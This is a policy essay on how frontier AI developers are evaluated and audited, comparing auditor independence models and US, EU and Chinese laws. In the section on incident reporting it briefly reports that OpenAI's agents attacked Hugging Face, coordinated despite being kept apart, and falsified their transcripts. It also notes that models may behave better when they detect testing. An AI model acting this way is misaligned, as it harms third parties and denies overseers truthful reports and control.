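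Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak with more staff.

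These terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has, although they may well satisfy the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The limits on conversations are the most damaging, because staff can point evaluators to problems that nobody has written down. In the worked example, the auditor learned about the newer model from a chance remark that it might never have heard under Apollo's terms.

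OpenAI's staff may also be cautious because they fear losing their jobs. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that their contact with outside evaluators was the cause, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, letting evaluators interview more people would not be enough, because employees would also need to know that they could answer honestly without being dismissed.

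## Who should choose, pay and check the auditor?

OpenAI negotiated Apollo's terms with Apollo and was free to refuse a deal. Most AI auditors are in the same position: the company they judge decides whether to give them access, what they may see and often what they may publish. Other industries have had this problem for much longer, and an Indian state has tested a solution in a randomised trial.

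### What an evaluator can lose

A financial auditor who writes a harsh opinion risks losing a fee. An AI evaluator who does the same may also lose access to unreleased models, free computing power and permission to publish. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful so that companies would invite them back, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

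Refusing developers' money does not fully secure an auditor's independence. According to NPR, METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers because it works with non-public models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing. Critics including David Sacks also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

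Developers also control the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. It got four, and cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

An evaluator may even hope the company will buy it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but another small firm might not.

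These accounts show why a reader might worry that an evaluator had softened a finding, and why an honest evaluator would find that hard to disprove, though none of them shows an evaluator doing so.

Disputes over what to publish from an audit have a fairly simple remedy, whoever pays the auditor. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the company, should decide what to withhold. The public version would still give the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Such a reviewer could have judged whether Anthropic needed to redact the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk.

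### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an outside audit every year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

Under the old system, an audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

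The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
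- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust in their smoke, but the back-checks found 59% of readings above it. Auditors had put 73% of dust readings just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

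| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still placed too many dust readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

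Factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their extreme readings are capped.

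The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. These factories were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

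The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new scheme got them at once. The trial was also short, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. The regulator was persuaded enough to require random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

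### Which parts carry over to AI?

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool should transfer best to AI, because these measures remove the auditor's reason to please the client and don't depend on what the auditor measures. An AI auditor would probably need a longer assignment than a factory auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn how a client works, and a frontier developer is at least as complicated to understand as a company's accounts.

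The back-checks are harder to copy for AI. Two laboratories that sample the same outlet pipe with the same equipment should get similar results. No comparable instrument exists for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better. Two auditors may disagree about a model's alignment because they asked different questions, so their disagreement wouldn't show that either had been dishonest.

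A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an auditor gains *B* from shading a report and loses *L* if someone exposes it. A second team re-checks a share *c* of audits, and each re-check has a probability *d* of exposing a false report. Shading the report pays when

*B* > *c* × *d* × *L*

If 20% of reports are back-checked, as in Gujarat, and a back-check always exposes a false report, the loss must be more than five times the gain to deter the auditor. If a back-check exposes only one false report in ten, the loss must be more than fifty times the gain. *B* may be large for a small non-profit that can't do its work without access to unreleased models.

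Much of an audit is easier to check than a model's alignment. A second team can read the same release records, or rerun a capability test on a stored copy of the model with the same settings. These back-checks would work best for compliance reviews and worst for opinions about what a model might do in the future.

Gujarat's auditors also had legal backing that AI auditors lack. A factory risked closure if it submitted no audit (although about 30% still didn't), and a bad reading could lead to a penalty. The White House Accord contains neither threat. A more honest audit would tell a developer's board more about its risks, but the Gujarat results suggest that companies change most when accurate findings can lead to penalties.

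### Financial auditing after Enron

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that, before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

Congress responded the next year by putting auditors under supervision. Companies still choose and pay them, but a non-profit board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, decides who may audit public companies, and investigates and fines audit firms. The rules also limit what else an auditor may sell to a client. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

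The board inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its staff reported in 2024 that about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors choose some audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, inspection evidently finds a lot of poor work without preventing it, perhaps because the client still decides whether to rehire the auditor.

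Credit ratings are a stronger warning against relying on a government licence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified agencies to rate packages of loans. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if one agency refused the top rating, the bank could take the package to a more compliant competitor. A study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

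Scholl argues against a proposal by Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, under which the government would license auditors and developers would choose among them. Participating developers would get some protection from lawsuits. He doubts that the threat of losing a licence would keep auditors strict, because the harm may appear years after they are paid, and governments hesitate to destroy a large audit firm when few others could replace it. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. These objections are convincing if the developer picks the auditor, but less so if someone else does.

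### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on companies even more directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, though Boeing still pays and promotes them.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 with the help of this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The House committee that investigated the crashes described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

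The FAA's own staff also lacked information, so poor delegation was only part of the failure. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about how the MCAS software worked. The group, which was responsible for training requirements, left MCAS out of its report, and U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention it.

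Delegation is defensible because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and most airliners approved this way have been very safe. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with them.

A government that accepts an AI developer's own test results has less protection than the FAA had with Boeing, because the developer's testers owe the government no duty. Embedded evaluators are in a better position because someone else employs them, but they also depend on what the developer's staff choose to tell them. The most useful lesson from Boeing may be that a regulator needs enough of its own experts to notice when an explanation is incomplete, even if it delegates most of the work.

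### Who gains influence under each arrangement?

AI companies currently pick their evaluators, but governments and researchers have proposed several alternatives. Some can be combined. For example, a levy determines only who pays, so it can be paired with a separate proposal for who chooses the auditor.

| Arrangement | Who gains influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks the auditor | The developer, which can drop a strict auditor | Auditors compete to be easy to work with |
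| The state assigns an auditor from a register | Officials who decide who is on the register | A short register leaves little to draw from |
| A levy on developers pays for audits | Whoever runs the fund | Developers can still shop around if they keep the choice |
| Insurers require an audit | Insurers, through prices and refusals | They care mainly about losses they would have to pay for |
| Federally funded research centres audit | The department that sponsors them | They may avoid criticising their sponsor |
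| Government evaluators audit | The administration in office | Politicians can suppress or redirect the findings |

The one advantage of the first arrangement is that a company that invites an auditor may explain more and act on the advice. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Bauer-Kahan fears instead that companies may commission tests for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both risks are plausible, but under a legal requirement even a company that does only the minimum must meet a standard somebody else wrote.

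Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says that pooled or government money should fund evaluators in the long term. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also wants companies and governments to pool the money. Cost should not be an obstacle, because even if a high-assurance audit cost $5 million a year for each of the five major American developers, the total would be only $25 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A developer that supports pooled funding in principle could begin paying into a fund now.

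Insurers have long played this role. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies, according to Koivula and Tlaie. Miles Brundage, who founded the audit research institute AVERI, expects insurers to push AI companies towards audits, and says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that "insurance moves fast". AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which might benefit. But while insurers can price the loss from a boiler explosion, an AI disaster could cost far more than any policy would pay, and the insurer has little financial reason to prevent the damage it doesn't cover.

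The Federation of American Scientists points out that federally funded research centres sign agreements with their sponsors that restrict outside work, so a developer could not easily become a client. The centres may be better suited to classified tests of hacking ability than to a general audit of a company, which its customers and employees also want to read.

Randomly assigning auditors and paying them from a levy looks like the strongest way to check whether developers keep their own rules. It comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and developers could still invite other evaluators for advice. But the assigned auditor would need a legal right to enter the developer's premises, see its records and use its models, because otherwise the developer could still decide what the auditor sees.

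### Independence from the government

An auditor who takes no money from developers may still depend on officials. The regulator in Gujarat wanted accurate readings, but the US government's interests are more complicated. It buys frontier models, wants American companies to stay ahead and has been in open conflict with at least one of them. Officials might want an auditor to overlook a problem in a model that the Pentagon needs, or to look especially hard at a company that has annoyed the president. Accenture would face little official pressure to overlook problems when it works for Anthropic, but it has a client to please. CAISSI has no developer as a client, but the White House stopped its predecessor from publishing.

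A separate legal body does not fully solve the problem either. The SEC, which appoints the accounting board, removed the board's chairman in June 2021, less than five months after a new president took office.

The design of the fund and the register can provide some protection. A levy set for several years would be harder to cut after an unwelcome report than an annual budget. The people who run the register could have fixed terms, and officials should not be able to repeat a draw because they dislike the result. The auditor could send its findings to the company's board and the government on the same day, then publish without permission from either, subject only to the security review. These protections would also make it harder for a new government to remove bad auditors, so someone would still have to inspect their work. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that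 other evaluators can judge the quality.

### Too few auditors

In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 firms audited factories in the two regions, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it needed. Frontier AI has only a few groups with comparable experience, and METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a register listed four qualified groups and two had ties to the developer, the random draw would be between the other two. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times.

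Auditing also takes an unusual range of skills. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list cybersecurity, privacy, mental health and physical safety, among others, and think auditors should examine the incentives inside a company as well as its technology. Small evaluators can't easily employ specialists in all these areas. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model".

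Many people with the skills to audit frontier developers learned them at one and still own shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. An auditor with shares in OpenAI would have a reason to go easy on OpenAI and to be hard on Anthropic, so barring her from auditing her former employer would not be enough. In September more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that sets minimum conditions for the auditing organisations themselves. Under these conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its reward depend on what it finds. Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, seems to fail the condition on other business.

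Brundage and colleagues recommend a public register of conflicts of interest and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Both are standard in finance, but a waiting period does more harm in AI. If an engineer has to wait two years after leaving a developer before she can work as an auditor, the models she knows how to test will no longer be in use. Making auditors wait before they join a company they have audited would do less harm, because they can keep auditing in the meantime. It might still deter some people from becoming auditors, since developers can pay a lot.

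The investment by Anthropic and Accenture should produce more trained evaluators, but many of them will have learned the job inside a company they may later have to evaluate.

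## Where has the law made safety frameworks and audits compulsory?

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to open their records to an outside auditor every year, which no other American state does. California has required published safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. European Union officials can test a model themselves and have it taken off the market. China reviews chatbots before the public can use them, while the United Kingdom still relies on agreements.

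### The European Union's Act and its code

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

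Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a framework with its own risk thresholds and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. It also sends the office a report on each new model, normally before release. The public may get only a summary.

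Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot while so few groups can do the work. The code is weaker on audits than on evaluations, because a company can largely rely on internal checks of whether it follows its own procedures.

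Companies that sign the code know what the Commission will look for, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act, and only formal European standards can create a legal presumption that it does. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but Article 55 still applies to it.

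The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The evaluators can access the model through an API or examine its source code. The Commission can then request that the developer fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

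The Commission issued information requests in late August 2026, within a month of gaining these powers. Such a request only helps officials learn about a model, but unlike with a voluntary tester's questionnaire, a developer can be fined for a false answer. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

### How California turned company practice into law

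California's legislators openly based their law on what companies were already doing. Their *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all developers reported enough. New York's legislators copied this finding almost word for word into *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, more ambitious California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. A California Legislature analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

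SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

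A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review it at least once a year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't see these summaries. This reporting duty is valuable because, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, a model can do harm without going on sale.

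Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Large developers must also include their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the document that developers already publish with their models, is enough if it contains the required information.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about a month before its safety report. If the model was above the computing threshold, the same delay would now break Californian law. Google could no longer rely on calling the model "experimental" either, because SB 53 exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a free product open to everyone would be hard to fit into that exemption.

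Outside testing remains voluntary under SB 53. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but it doesn't have to hire any. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore wouldn't stop a developer from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but it also gives the company a reason to word them cautiously. A developer can be fined for continuing after it wrote "we will pause", but probably not if it wrote "we may consider pausing".

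### Which incidents must a developer report?

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury, although a stolen copy could become dangerous months after the theft.

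Nobody appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents communicated with each other even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and some falsified parts of their transcripts. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it did. A reporting duty is most useful for near misses like this one, so the definition would be better if it clearly included them.

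SB 53 also protects employees who tell the attorney general or certain others about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, although other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. The law does not include outside evaluators among the people staff may safely tell, so it would not fully address the fears that Mikita Balesni described at OpenAI.

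### New York drops an audit and adds an office

New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit among the RAISE Act's duties, with a redacted report for the public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that month but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought the act into line with California's law. The amended version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, requires no audit.

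New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, a period that can begin once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Fines can reach $3 million for each repeat violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers each pay a proportional share of the office's costs, so its funding doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill.

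A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies its owners and contacts. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

### What will Illinois's auditors be able to see?

Illinois adopted most of the same rules in July 2026 and added a compulsory audit. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. Those rules require developers to follow their own frameworks, so the audit is mainly a compliance review.

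The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer decides which restrictions to impose on access, and can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying or even note-taking. Some of these restrictions make sense for documents that could help someone steal model weights, but an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding months later.

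The report must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any material breaches and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. These officials are therefore entitled only to a version that the developer has edited. However, other parts of the act exempt the full report from freedom of information requests, which suggests that officials may sometimes hold it.

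Developers still choose and pay their auditors, unlike in the Gujarat trial. Illinois bans fees that depend on the findings and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still have a reason to please developers that might rehire them. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". It presumably excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it's less clear whether it excludes a business partner, as Accenture is of Anthropic.

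A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so paying the first fine could be cheaper than the audit. A well-known company would probably still want to avoid the publicity of being fined.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about auditors. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider the organizations' technical expertise and independence, and develop procedures for suspending those that mislead it or do poor work. Companies may pay them at market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. AB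 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

SB 813's sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "landmark law" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit, so its effect will depend on demand. Unlike Fathom's licensing proposal, SB 813 doesn't protect audited developers from lawsuits. A court can treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

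Illinois will require audits but will have no list of approved auditors. California will have a process for approving auditors, though it won't require anyone to use them. The two measures would work better together, but California's criteria are due on the same day that Illinois's audit requirement begins, so developers may hire their first auditors under the Illinois law before California has designated any.

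| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028; registration from January 2027 |
| Outside check | Model evaluation under the code, with exceptions | Voluntary | Voluntary | Annual compliance audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
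| Officials can test or withdraw a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines differ even more than they appear to in the table. The EU could fine a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A $1 million fine would be about 0.005% of a $20 billion annual turnover.

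### The federal effort to override state law

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want one national standard instead of state laws. Congress could create one by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption, but so far it hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

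Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The task force started in January, but several other steps had stalled by May, including the Commerce Department's review of which laws were onerous, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March the White House urged Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, though not from enforcing general laws on fraud or child protection (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override some conflicting state laws.

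These steps are weaker than a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But federal pressure can work without a court victory. In May, Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder, notice-based law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Officials in other states will have noticed the change, although the original act was not aimed specifically at frontier developers.

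In Congress, a June 2026 draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have set tougher audit rules than any state law, requiring large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, and that CAISI would have received $300 million over three years.

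The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It is unclear from this wording alone whether Illinois's audit requirement would count as new, since the governor had already signed it into law but the audits don't start until 2028.

The politics changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In early December 2026 the California, New York and Illinois laws all stood, and the question of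 whether to override them will pass to the new Congress in January.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants a consistent standard because companies can face contradictory state rules. He gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that could prove them (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it provides little evidence about rules for a few frontier developers.

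The argument that state laws create a patchwork of rules is weaker for frontier developers because California, New York and Illinois deliberately use almost the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national standard. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and passing Illinois's audit doesn't violate any New York rule.

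Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal floor seems the better compromise, since it would guarantee a minimum everywhere while letting states respond to new dangers. Courts or officials would have to decide which of two laws is stricter, but that is easier when both cover the same few subjects.

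The states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal rule. Illinois goes further and would accept a federal regime in place of its own, only if that regime also requires independent audits.

### China reviews first, and Britain relies on agreements

China's rules are closer to licensing. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most chatbots. In practice, officials test the service and the company waits for them to accept its registration, so the process works much like approval before launch.

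China's earlier review doesn't necessarily protect better against catastrophe. A 2024 technical document calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination and people's legal rights. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden subjects and still be good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, whereas California's law covers internal use.

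Chinese companies have made voluntary promises about these other dangers. In December 2024, seventeen signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, including a promise to test their models by attacking them. But none of China's three Seoul signatories had published a safety framework a year later, so a strict legal regime evidently does not make companies keep promises on subjects the law doesn't cover.

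Britain has no equivalent law, although the governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

A statute could require companies that sell models in Britain to let UK AISI test them first. It would help less with models that aren't on sale there, such as Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. If providing access became too burdensome, a developer could also release a model later in Britain than elsewhere. The government may therefore worry that a statute would put at risk the access it now gets through goodwill, but others can easily interrupt that access, as the White House did in September.

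### Does turning promises into law make oversight fairer?

One argument for legislation is that it holds companies to the same rules. Companies that never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul faced no legal penalty. A statute stops a company from gaining an advantage by ignoring a duty that its competitors fulfil. It also gives companies more certainty, for example about when a safety report is due.

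The state laws don't fully equalize companies' obligations, because each company must follow only the framework it wrote for itself. California's law would not have removed Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause, because it doesn't require competitors to make a similar pledge. The European system comes closer to equalizing obligations, because the Commission can challenge a developer's measures as inadequate even if the developer followed them perfectly.

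Legislators may also fix the rules too early. A threshold of 10^26 operations could miss a dangerous model if developers learn to train more efficiently, and it could eventually cover many ordinary ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. The EU also put the details in a code, which is easier to revise than a statute.

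Another objection is that the largest firms have shaped the rules to fit what they already do. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers that already comply in California and New York should need only modest adjustments for most of Illinois's law. The $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups the most expensive duties, but a small company with a very capable model therefore needs neither a framework nor an audit. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and left the problem for a later law.

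Illinois's audit requirement is likely to be hardest on companies that have just crossed the revenue threshold. From 2028, they will have 90 days to hire an auditor who understands frontier models and has no financial interest in the company. Latham & Watkins warn that few candidates will qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. OpenAI and Anthropic already have evaluators working in their offices, but a newcomer may have to compete for the remaining candidates.

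## What legal powers stand behind voluntary oversight?

US officials can restrict exports, require companies to fill government orders first, cut off a supplier and investigate false promises, but they can't fine a developer for refusing a test. Congress created these powers for other purposes. The Trump administration used two of them against Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

### Self-regulation in the state's shadow

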